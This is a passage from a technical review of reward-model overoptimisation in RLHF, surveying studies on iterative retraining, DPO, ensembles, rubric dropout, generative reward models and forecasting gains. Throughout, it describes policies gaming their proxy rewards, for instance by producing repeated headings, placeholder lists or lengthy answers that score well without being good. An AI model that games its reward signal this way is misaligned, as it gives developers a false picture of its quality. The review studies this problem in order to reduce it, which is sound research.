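Policies that continued from the previous round did badly because each round was long enough to overoptimise the policy, and the next round started from the damaged version. When the researchers always continued from the last policy, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers, which gives later training less to learn from. Starting each round from a point partway between the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did badly. A developer who continues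 with the same policy should therefore stop each round before gold reward peaks.

For most methods the improvement became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four in every setup.

### Which assumption fails?

The levelling off casts most doubt on the assumption that α and β stayed constant. If they had, a fourth round of the same length would have added as much as the first.

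The experiment isn't a clean test of the formula, though. Gao and colleagues' derivation describes a policy that continues from round to round, while the most successful setup restarted the policy each round. A restarted policy covers the whole distance in one round, and even with a perfect proxy it could do no better than a policy trained directly against the gold model. Wolf and colleagues saw the gap between proxy and gold reward shrink as the gains did, so the gains may have levelled off partly because the proxy had little left to learn. The setups that did continue the policy overshot the peak in the first round, so they are poor tests too. The datasets were also small, and larger ones might have supported more rounds.

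*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports gains that last slightly longer. Its method collects no new comparisons but retrains the reward model on the existing ones, giving more weight to those that resemble the current policy's answers. In a single run of a summarisation test with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the win rate judged by a gold model kept rising in the fourth and fifth rounds, though it seemed to level off at the fifth.

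The same work gives evidence that rounds can be too short. Retraining the reward model after every 10,000 policy updates gave significantly worse results than retraining it less often, even at the same divergence. A likely reason is that PPO, the training algorithm, relies on a second network that predicts the reward the policy will receive. Whenever the reward model changes, these predictions are wrong for a while, and so are the updates based on them. The problem may therefore come from PPO more than from the reward model.

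### Updating after every 64 choices

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind successfully used much shorter rounds. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and updated both it and the reward model after every 64 choices. Their algorithm doesn't use PPO's second network, and it adjusts the existing reward model instead of training a new one. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro made the choices in place of people. It chose at random according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so its labels could conflict as people's do.

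The best version needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate of ordinary training on 200,000 choices collected in advance. An intermediate method also beat ordinary training, but it needed repeated full training runs because it retrained the reward model from scratch and restarted the policy every 25,600 choices.

The tenfold saving came only partly from fresh data, because the best version also selected which answers to compare. For each prompt it generated 16 answers, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted which answer in each possible pair the judge would choose. The algorithm then requested a label for the pair on which the predictions varied most. In one example, the task was to classify the sentiment of a passage about water intake as positive or negative. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", and the least informative was "Positive"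 and "Positive sentiment".

Earlier algorithms of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed, even though they were updated frequently and kept receiving new labels. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, which pushed the policy slightly toward the answers it had just produced.

They also project that a million choices collected during training would be as effective as a billion collected in advance. This is much less certain than the tenfold result, because it extends the curve for ordinary training to 5,000 times the size of the largest dataset they used, and the fitted formula assumes that the win rate eventually approaches 100%. The study measures win rate against the number of labels, so it shows that fresh labels are worth more but not how the best divergence changes.

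### When retraining repeats the error

The next reward model is trained on answers the policy generates, so the policy's mistakes shape it. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this loop can reinforce the errors a policy exploits. In a small simulation, they gave a neural reward model the true scores of the policy's latest attempts at each of 4,000 iterations. The policy approached the best answer, then drifted away. The drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality, and a larger one often helped considerably.

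Their method accounts for how the reward model would change if it trained on a particular answer. An overrated answer would lose points once someone labelled it, so the method lowers its reward in advance. They tested this on a 1-billion-parameter language model, with another model supplying the preferences and a third judging the final answers to 817 questions. The corrected policy won 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties when the method had access to the simulated judge while selecting answers. It won 55% when the method had to estimate the errors from the reward model's own recent changes, as a developer would, and nearly half of all comparisons were ties.

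New labels also have to come from a reliable source. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* retrained the judge after each round on current images, using labels the judge had produced itself. The judge's agreement with the outside panel recovered to 0.50 after the first retraining but only to 0.19 after the fourth, and it fell again within each round.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, had more success without new labels. Their reward model also receives the policy's internal activations, and a small part of it updates at every step on pairs made from the answers it scored highest and lowest. The method raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which a language model judges, by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points over the same training without it. These pairs add no information about what people prefer, so the method can't correct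 a mistake that the original labels never revealed.

### Fifteen versions with real users

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe a much longer series of rounds at Meta, for chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions and collected new conversations and comparisons between versions. As in Wolf and colleagues' most reliable setup, they trained each policy from the same base model instead of continuing from the previous policy. They released eight versions to the public and tested each for a week on randomly chosen users. Seven increased engagement.

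These gains didn't level off after three rounds. The 14th version raised engagement breadth, a measure of how regularly people used the chatbots, by 8.8%, and depth, the amount of use among active users, by 11.2%. The product and the training methods also changed over this period, so the gains didn't come only from retraining the reward models. Engagement is also a different goal from giving answers that people would prefer on reflection.

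The failure was the 12th version, which lowered engagement depth by 2.9% and hardly changed breadth. On prompts from public users, the reward model scored this version's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, it did so only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimised too far against the reward model in a single round. They now aim for a reward-model win rate of about 60% over the previous version and treat 65% as the maximum. The next three versions stayed within this limit and increased engagement again. However, a threshold based largely on one failure may not suit other products.

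## Do other training methods and other kinds of reward follow the same curve?

Quality also tends to rise and then fall when a policy learns directly from comparisons, or when its reward comes from a checklist or a written verdict instead of a numerical score. The formulas Gao and colleagues fitted have less support outside their own setup, and the coefficients don't carry over. Several remedies make the fall smaller, and one of them, combining reward models, can also raise quality before any fall begins.

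### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It starts from the best possible policy under a KL penalty, which gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving this for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term shared by all answers to x

Every policy therefore implies a reward for each answer. Putting this implicit reward into the pairwise logistic loss cancels the shared term and leaves

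loss = −log σ( β · log(π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)) − β · log(π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)) )

where w is the preferred answer and l the other one. To express 73% confidence in w, a reward gap of 1, the policy must multiply the odds of w against l by e^(1/β). That is a factor of 7 at β = 0.5 and 22,000 at β = 0.1, so a smaller β lets the policy move further.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries, with seven values of β for each. GPT-4 judged how often a policy's summary beat the human-written one.

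For all three methods, the win rate rose with divergence and then fell. Policies with large divergence budgets peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. IPO's win rate fell the least, and at 6.9 billion parameters it fell little or not at all.

The smallest policies moved furthest from the reference and started to get worse almost immediately. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size had little effect on where gold reward peaked. The two results are compatible because in DPO the policy is also the reward model, and a larger reward model can undergo more optimisation before gold reward falls.

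Rafailov and colleagues then fitted d(α − β log d), the formula for reinforcement learning, with the win rate in place of gold reward. Here β is a fitted coefficient, not the β in the DPO loss. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the divergence itself, but a quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as d grows, but they don't show that the formula needs the logarithm. The formula eventually drops below zero, which a win rate can't do, so the fit must fail at large enough d.

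DPO tends to make answers longer, which could explain the fall in win rate. Rafailov and colleagues added a correction for length when training the 2.8-billion-parameter policy, but the win rate still fell, and the correction may have made the fall worse. At small divergences, the corrected policy did worse than the ordinary one. Length accounted for more of the implicit reward in the 1-billion-parameter policy than in larger ones, and for more of it under tight divergence budgets. They suggest that a policy relies on simple features when it has little capacity or a tight divergence budget.

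A developer can't find the peak from the usual training statistics. The accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no relation to the win rate for DPO and SLiC. It had a weak relation for IPO, but only because larger policies had both higher accuracy and better summaries.

### Why direct methods decline

There is no separate reward model to exploit, so the fall needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. The data contain two comparisons, one preferring A and the other preferring B. The loss depends only on the probability of A relative to B, and it is lowest when the two are equal. A policy that gives A and B 50% each minimises the loss, but so does one that gives them 1% each and C 98%, even though nobody judged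 C.

The same thing happened in a small experiment where researchers trained a neural network on one comparison between two sequences of actions. All three methods made both sequences less likely and shifted substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. In ordinary RLHF, a reward model scores such new answers, though perhaps wrongly, but no model or person scores them when DPO runs on a fixed dataset.

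### Can a KL penalty raise the peak?

In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early, though they warned that this might depend on training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. This limit seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

Later experiments show that a badly chosen penalty can leave a policy with a lower gold score. Coste and colleagues eliminated the fall in gold reward for a single reward model with a penalty of 0.2, but the final gold reward was significantly lower. Raychev and colleagues lowered the penalty weight β from 0.1 to 0.002 in a version of DPO that labels fresh answers throughout training. The policy's best rating from the gold judge rose from about 380 to over 1,100 Elo points, and the smallest β gave the best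 result. Those runs lasted only 260 steps, so they may have ended before the weakly penalised policies reached their peaks. A penalty can hold a policy near its peak or stop it far short, but neither experiment shows a penalty raising the peak.

A policy partway through training may not have the highest reward possible at its current divergence, which complicates reading such curves. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each penalty, instead of following one policy through training.

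### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, an answer that gets too high a score from one may not get too high a score from the others. Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models and combined their scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose a bad answer gets scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0, while a good answer gets 1.5 from all five models. The bad answer ranks higher by average score, 1.64 to 1.5, but the good answer ranks higher by lowest score, 1.5 to 0.9.

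| Way of combining | Bad answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.64 | 1.50 |
| Lowest score | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Average minus half the variance | 0.94 | 1.50 |

The average still favours the bad answer because of one faulty score. The two cautious rules favour the good one.

With best-of-n at n = 12,500 and reward models of 44 million parameters, the ensembles raised final gold reward by about 30% over the average single model when the labels were clean. When the researchers reversed 25% of the labels, the gain was about 75%. The cautious rules showed no overoptimisation in either case, but averaging led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

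Part of the ensemble's gain with noisy labels comes from avoiding the decline in gold reward, since the comparison uses gold reward at the end of the search. Avoiding a decline can't explain much of the gain with clean labels, because single models hardly declined within this range. With clean labels, the ensemble improved the whole upper part of the curve.

For reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the fall but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large. Using an ensemble added to the gains from larger reward models and more data. An ensemble of four models worked about as well as one of five.

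Running several reward models takes a lot of computing resources. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a method that needs less, using one 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with three output layers. With a single output layer and ordinary PPO, gold reward rose and then fell as usual, but it fell less with three.

### Errors that every reward model shares

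Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, reached a less optimistic conclusion using comparisons labelled by people. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one into five reward models. Accuracy on held-out preference comparisons hardly varied between the 25 reward models of a given size. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining each chose from the same 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time.

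They compared ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. A larger reward model, trained on the same human comparisons, judged best-of-n summaries against ordinary ones from the reference policy:

| Reward model, 3 billion parameters | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Ensemble, different fine-tuning | 87.3% |
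| Ensemble, different pretraining | 90.0% |

Under reinforcement learning, the judge's score still fell in some runs, most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles of differently pretrained models, where it fell only at the smallest size. Scores from a separate language model that had not trained on these comparisons fell more often, so the first judge probably shared some of the reward models' errors.

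The policies' answers show what those errors were. About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When the researchers rewarded factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made factual errors less likely.

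All the ensemble's members rewarded these habits, so neither the average nor the variance revealed the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong way. This may also be why Coste and colleagues had better results, since randomly reversing labels doesn't introduce the consistent preference for lists or long answers that human labels can contain.

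### Limiting how much one high score can count

Huang and colleagues, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, change how the answer is selected and keep a single reward model. Best-of-n uses n for two purposes, finding good answers and setting how hard to optimise. Their method, called pessimistic selection, separates the two. It aims to give each answer the probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max(0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β)

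where β sets the strength of optimisation and λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the best policy when the penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, which charges far more than KL divergence for making a rare answer common.

Suppose one answer in a million has a mistaken score of 20, and all the others score 0. At β = 1, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the rare answer's odds by e^20 and produces it 99.8% of the time. Under the formula above, the rare answer's probability rises only about 21-fold, to 0.002%.

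To draw from this distribution, the algorithm samples a batch of answers and estimates λ from their scores. It then goes through the answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. Drawing more samples brings the result closer to the intended distribution without optimising more strongly. Huang and colleagues proved that, once the sample is large enough, the shortfall in true reward stays below a fixed bound however many more answers the algorithm draws.

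Pessimistic selection should also do better than best-of-n when each is at its best setting. If the reward model's typical error falls eightfold, the worst-case bound on the shortfall falls eightfold for pessimistic selection but only fourfold for best-of-n with the ideal n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The measured gains are smaller. The researchers tested both methods with the language model Phi-3-Mini on grade-school mathematics, where an answer key decides which answers are correct:

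| Reward model | Change in accuracy, best of 8,192 | Change in accuracy, pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma, 2B | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama, 3B | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Each figure has a standard error or similar margin of about one point. With the weakest reward model, pessimistic selection avoided a clear loss but gained little over the reference policy. With the two strongest, it made no clear difference. The comparison also favours the new method, because the researchers chose its best β but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. When the reward model is weak, best-of-n does better at smaller n. Huang and colleagues suspect that tasks with only right and wrong answers suit best-of-n unusually well. So far, the experiments give clearer evidence that the new method protects against the fall than that it raises the peak.

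### When the reward is a checklist

For open-ended tasks, some developers write a list of criteria for each prompt, called a rubric, with items such as "mentions the main side effects" or "is well organised". A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters this way on medical and science questions. They used the GRPO algorithm, sampling 16 answers to each prompt and reinforcing those that scored above the group's average.

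GPT-4o mini graded the answers during training. Every 20 steps, both it and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs about 20 times as much, graded answers to a separate set of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's grades were the gold score.

On medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 percentage points by step 600, so the training judge was not just adding a fixed amount to the gold score. On science questions, the gold score dropped from 67.5% to about 46%. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content.

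The remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for all 16 answers to a prompt. On average this doesn't change which answers training favours, but it makes the signal noisier for answers that depend on a single criterion. Suppose one answer gains one point from a single criterion and another gains a tenth of a point from each of ten. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being ignored, both answers keep half a point on average, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.16 for the second. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

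| 8-billion-parameter policy | Medical: peak | Medical: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria mainly slowed the decline. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, and stopping the ordinary run at the right step would have given a better policy than either run produced late in training. Dropping criteria kept its advantage over the ordinary run when the researchers extended training to two full passes through the data. Dropping similar criteria together helped further, since a near-duplicate could otherwise keep rewarding the same shortcut. Giving more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differed produced worse results than leaving the rubric unchanged. The researchers ran each condition only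 once, so small differences in the table mean little.

### When the reward is a written verdict

Raychev and colleagues found that generative reward models were more accurate when they reasoned before judging. They then used reward models with and without reasoning to train story-writing policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each policy wrote two stories per prompt, the reward model picked one, and DPO updated the policy on that choice. The gold model that had labelled the reward models' training data rated the results.

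Reward models that gave only a verdict were less accurate than reasoning reward models, but they produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. At the peak, policies trained on verdicts alone led by an average of 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. They then lost an average of 60 points by the end of training, compared with 130 for policies trained with reasoning models. In one experiment with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a reasoning reward model of the same size, the policy's rating fell from 803 to 501. A policy that learned from an untrained version of that reward model finished higher, at 542.

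Enlarging the reward model helped even when it was already larger than the policy. Across 16 configurations, each doubling of the reward model's size was associated with an average gain of 136 points for verdict-only models and 116 for reasoning models. Raychev and colleagues don't present these averages as a forecast, and the set of runs behind them is sparse.

With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning reward model, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320. Smaller policies were still near their best when training ended. Gao and colleagues found no effect of policy size, but they measured divergence from the initial policy rather than training steps. Larger policies may have reached the same divergence in fewer steps.

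The gold ratings may be unreliable. The gold model belongs to the same family as the reward models and also gives only a verdict, so it may favour policies trained with similar models. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated verdict-only policy opened with the same line. A different judge preferred the verdict-only policies' stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to settle the matter.

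Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, also found that a generative reward model's advantage in ranking answers largely disappeared when they used it for reinforcement learning. They blame the way verdicts are converted into scores. Developers often use the verdict's probability as the reward, but this probability tends to move close to certainty after the model writes out its reasoning. Rewarding each answer for the number of other answers it beats raised the policy's result on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.8% to 41.3%. Raychev and colleagues trained directly on the choices, so this conversion can't explain their result.

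The decline also occurs in much larger policies. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance trained policies of about 25 and 150 billion parameters. Their generative reward model compared each answer with a reference answer, and programs checked answers to tasks such as coding. In an initial run, overall test scores peaked around step 3,500 and then declined. Expanding the training set from one million to six million prompts brought no improvement.

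About 90% of the new prompts produced answers that the reward model scored above the reference answer. The researchers read the high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the references, and that those with higher scores exploited the reward model more severely. They got better results by keeping only the tenth of new prompts with the lowest scores and starting training with coding and mathematics, which together raised the score on one of their test sets by 1.1 points. Rewards from programs that check the answer were the hardest to exploit, followed by rewards from a generative model that had a known correct answer. Rewards from a generative model that had only a sampled answer for reference were the easiest to exploit.

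### What carries over between methods

The same curve, with diminishing returns followed by a peak, appears across direct training, reinforcement learning, rubrics and written verdicts. The judges include people, language models and larger reward models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also finds that overoptimisation persists across RLHF, DPO and selection among samples. Some runs, such as those with the largest IPO policies, show no fall after the gains. This doesn't prove that a method is immune, because the peak may lie beyond the range tested.

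The exact formula is much less general. Only the direct-training study tested the formula against divergence, and its results could not distinguish the logarithmic form from a quadratic in d. The rubric and ByteDance studies plot quality against training steps, whose effect depends on the learning rate and batch size, so their curves can confirm that quality peaks but can't test a law stated in terms of d.

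The coefficients are specific to the combination of policy, reward, training method and judge. Gold reward in standard deviations, win rates and Elo ratings are different units, so an α from one study can't be applied directly to another. The effect of policy size also depends on whether the policy serves as the reward model. A developer who changes the training method can expect another peak but has to measure again where it occurs.

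## Can the gain from a training run be forecast?

Developers can predict the rest of a gold-reward curve fairly well from measurements of its early part, at least for best-of-n. Predicting the curve from a reward model's accuracy, before any optimisation, is much less reliable. Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n better than those of reinforcement learning, which also depend on how widely the reward model's scores vary and on which policy is being trained.

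### A forecast worked through

A full forecast has four steps. The reward model's size and the number of comparisons it was trained on give its accuracy or loss. The accuracy gives the coefficients α and β of the gold-reward curve, which determine the position and height of the peak. The gain at the peak then converts to a win rate against the reference policy.

Suppose a developer has a 10-billion-parameter reward model trained on 80,000 comparisons and is thinking of buying 240,000 more. Anthropic's formula for helpfulness data, with natural logarithms, predicts that accuracy will rise from 70.4% to 72.5%.

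The next step needs a guess. Gao and colleagues found smooth trends in α and β for reward model size but not for data. Assume reinforcement learning with α = 0.4, as in the earlier examples, and assume that the extra comparisons lower β by a tenth, from 0.15 to 0.135. The peak formulas do the rest:

| | 80,000 comparisons | 320,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.4% | 72.5% |
| β (assumed) | 0.150 | 0.135 |
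| KL divergence at the peak (nats) | 28 | 51 |
| Gold reward at the peak | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Elo gain over the reference policy | 138 | 167 |
| Win rate against the reference policy | 69% | 72% |

The last two rows also assume that one standard deviation of gold reward equals one unscaled unit of reward. This assumption is needed because gold reward is in standard deviations, while the sigmoid and the figure of 174 Elo points apply to unscaled units. It is plausible because it implies that a person comparing two ordinary answers picks the higher-scored one about 73% of the time, close to the accuracy of real reward models. If a standard deviation were only half a unit, people would pick the higher-scored answer 63% of the time, and the gain in the first column would be 69 Elo points. If it were two units, the figures would be 83% and 276 points.

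The win rates are also a little high because they come from applying the sigmoid to the average reward gap. The gap varies between prompts, and very large gaps add little to the win rate because the sigmoid flattens out. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.4 units, as they would for two independent draws, the 69% becomes about 64%.

On these assumptions, the extra comparisons would add 29 Elo points, so the new policy would beat the old one about 54% of the time. Most of the uncertainty comes from the guess about β. The gain would be 13 points if the extra data lowered β by 5%, and 77 points if it lowered β by 20%.

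### Extending a curve that has already started

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly forecast the results they later collected, up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The test covered only a short range, though, because the distance d grew from 2.4 to 3.2 while the number of samples grew 60-fold.

A wrong formula could still have failed this test. In the earlier best-of-n example, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.12, gold reward is 0.48 at d = 1 and 0.75 at n = 1,000. The logarithmic formula for reinforcement learning can pass through the same two points, and between them the two curves differ by at most about 0.03. By n = 60,000, predicted gold reward falls to 0.70 under the best-of-n formula but rises to 0.81 under the logarithmic one.

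The evidence that gains can be forecast is weaker for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues fitted the coefficients to the early part of each reinforcement learning run and extended the curves to larger divergences. They were satisfied with the extrapolation but published it only as plots, without error figures, and they claim an advance prediction only for best-of-n.

Proxy reward was harder to extrapolate than gold reward. The same formulas, fitted to proxy scores at small divergences, gave forecasts that were too low at larger divergences for both methods. Proxy reward that climbs faster than forecast therefore doesn't show that a run is going unusually well.

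Because the coefficients vary smoothly with reward model size, the formulas can also predict the peak for a size that nobody has trained. However, the trend did not extend down to the two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters. These did little better than guessing, and Gao and colleagues left them out of the fits.

Aouad and colleagues avoided α and β by fitting the highest gold reward directly as a function of the number of comparisons. That removes the most doubtful step, but the developer must first measure the gain at several dataset sizes, with the same policy, method and judge.

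### From accuracy to gain

When the true reward is Gaussian and the proxy's only error is independent Gaussian noise, accuracy determines what share of any gain in proxy reward is real:

real share = sin²(π · (accuracy − ½))

Accuracy here means the share of pairs that the proxy ranks in the same order as the true reward. The formula follows because a proxy and true reward with correlation ρ agree on the order of a pair with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, and the real share of a gain is ρ². An accuracy of 70% gives a real share of 35%, 75% gives 50%, and 80% gives 65%, so in this range five points of accuracy would change the real share by about 15 points.

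Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, calculated this relationship numerically and compared it with experiments. They trained ten 8-billion-parameter reward models on the same comparisons, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimised a policy against the proxy and calculated its gain in gold-model score as a fraction of the gain from optimising directly against the gold model.

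Accuracy correlated with this fraction at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, so it accounted for about 57% and 41% of the variation. Proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. With one gold model, gold reward hardly fell as optimisation continued, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy. Wen and colleagues suggest that errors other than independent noise caused the deviations from the predicted relationship. All ten reward models came from the same starting model and differed only in how many labels were wrong, so accuracy might predict even less among reward models built differently.

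The forecast also depends on how developers measure accuracy. For best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics questions had a rank correlation of 0.61 with results in mathematics, while accuracy on code had one of only 0.24. For PPO, the correlation for mathematics was only 0.15. Ranking five answers per prompt instead of two slightly improved the overall forecasts. Expected calibration error, a common measure of calibration, was almost useless as a predictor.

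Loss might forecast the gain better than accuracy does, since it also reflects how confident the mistakes are. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss give equal gold reward, and their test of repeated passes supports this somewhat. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left gold reward unchanged and gave almost the same loss as one pass (0.684 against 0.686). A single pass over 8,000 comparisons raised gold reward and lowered the loss to 0.655, though all three models were still close to guessing.

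### Tests on benchmarks and with voters

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has the largest comparison of reward models' accuracy with later results. On most of the benchmark's questions, a reward model must find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers also had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers written by an 8-billion-parameter policy, on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

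The forecast was much less accurate for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy against 17 reward models and averaged its results on nine tasks. Before training, the policy scored 54.1. A version trained by DPO on the same kind of comparisons scored 60.3. Most reasonably good reward models produced policies close to that, although the reward models' own benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. A low benchmark score was some indication of a poor result, but the policy improved little as the benchmark score rose above a moderate level.

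Policies often failed to improve when trained against some of the highest-scoring reward models. These reward models had started from a different language model than the policy, or had learned from a different set of prompts than the policy trained on. Weakening the KL penalty didn't remove the problem. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model, instead of using the published reward model.

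Both experiments used benchmarks or a gold model as the judge, whereas Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They had nine well-known reward models score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, with all the answers written by Llama 3.1 8B. From each reward model's scores they built a set of comparisons and used it to train a copy of Llama by DPO. Over six days, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting policies and three unmodified models, without knowing which model had written which answer.

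The best policy gained 38 Elo points over the original, enough to win about 55% of comparisons. Four of the nine policies scored below the original, but by less than the margin of error. A 7-billion-parameter reward model produced a policy 31 points better than the 20-billion-parameter model from the same family did. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy.

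Accuracy on earlier Chatbot Arena votes was the best predictor of the new policies' ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. The results probably differed because the first test used votes from the same kind of people who later judged the policies. With only nine reward models, though, the true correlation for the first test could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The negative result for RewardBench is also uncertain, because the researchers had chosen reward models that scored well on it, which left a narrow range of scores to compare.

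Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the policy's rating better than its average score did. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training.

### When the most accurate reward model isn't the best

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 language models with PPO to answer ambiguous factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. The reward models' accuracy ranged from 44% to 77%. In each task, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy rather than the most accurate one. The researchers suspect that the most accurate reward models led to overfitting.

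There are three reasons to treat this result with caution. The judges were three other reward models with accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71%, hardly better than the most accurate ones used for training. The researchers varied accuracy by training the reward models for different numbers of steps, so everything else that changes during training varied with it. They also picked the best of many runs, and many more of the reward models were moderately accurate than were among the most accurate, so a moderately accurate one was likely to come out best by chance alone.

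There is a better-understood way for an accurate reward model to disappoint. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also uses their size. Consider a policy with a separate adjustable weight for each answer. The pressure to raise the weight of answer y is

π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

Suppose the policy gives two answers a probability of 50% each. If one reward model scores them 1 and 0, the pressure on the better answer is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If another scores them 0.51 and 0.49, the pressure is 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005. Both models rank the pair correctly, but training starts 50 times more slowly with the second.

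The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over the answers the policy is likely to give to one prompt. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the time needed for a given gain is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to one eighth therefore at least doubles the minimum training time that the proof guarantees. The bound applies to gains in both true and proxy reward, however accurate the reward model is.

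Multiplying a reward model's scores by ten would raise their variance a hundredfold, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A reward model can still have low variance on that scale if it gives almost the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce, even if it distinguishes between the rarer ones.

They tested the theory with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and a gold reward model. They trained five ordinary reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. A sixth was the gold model with its scores compressed into a narrower range without changing their order.

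| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% policy's answers | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% policy's answers | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% policy's answers | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| Trained on other models' answers only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
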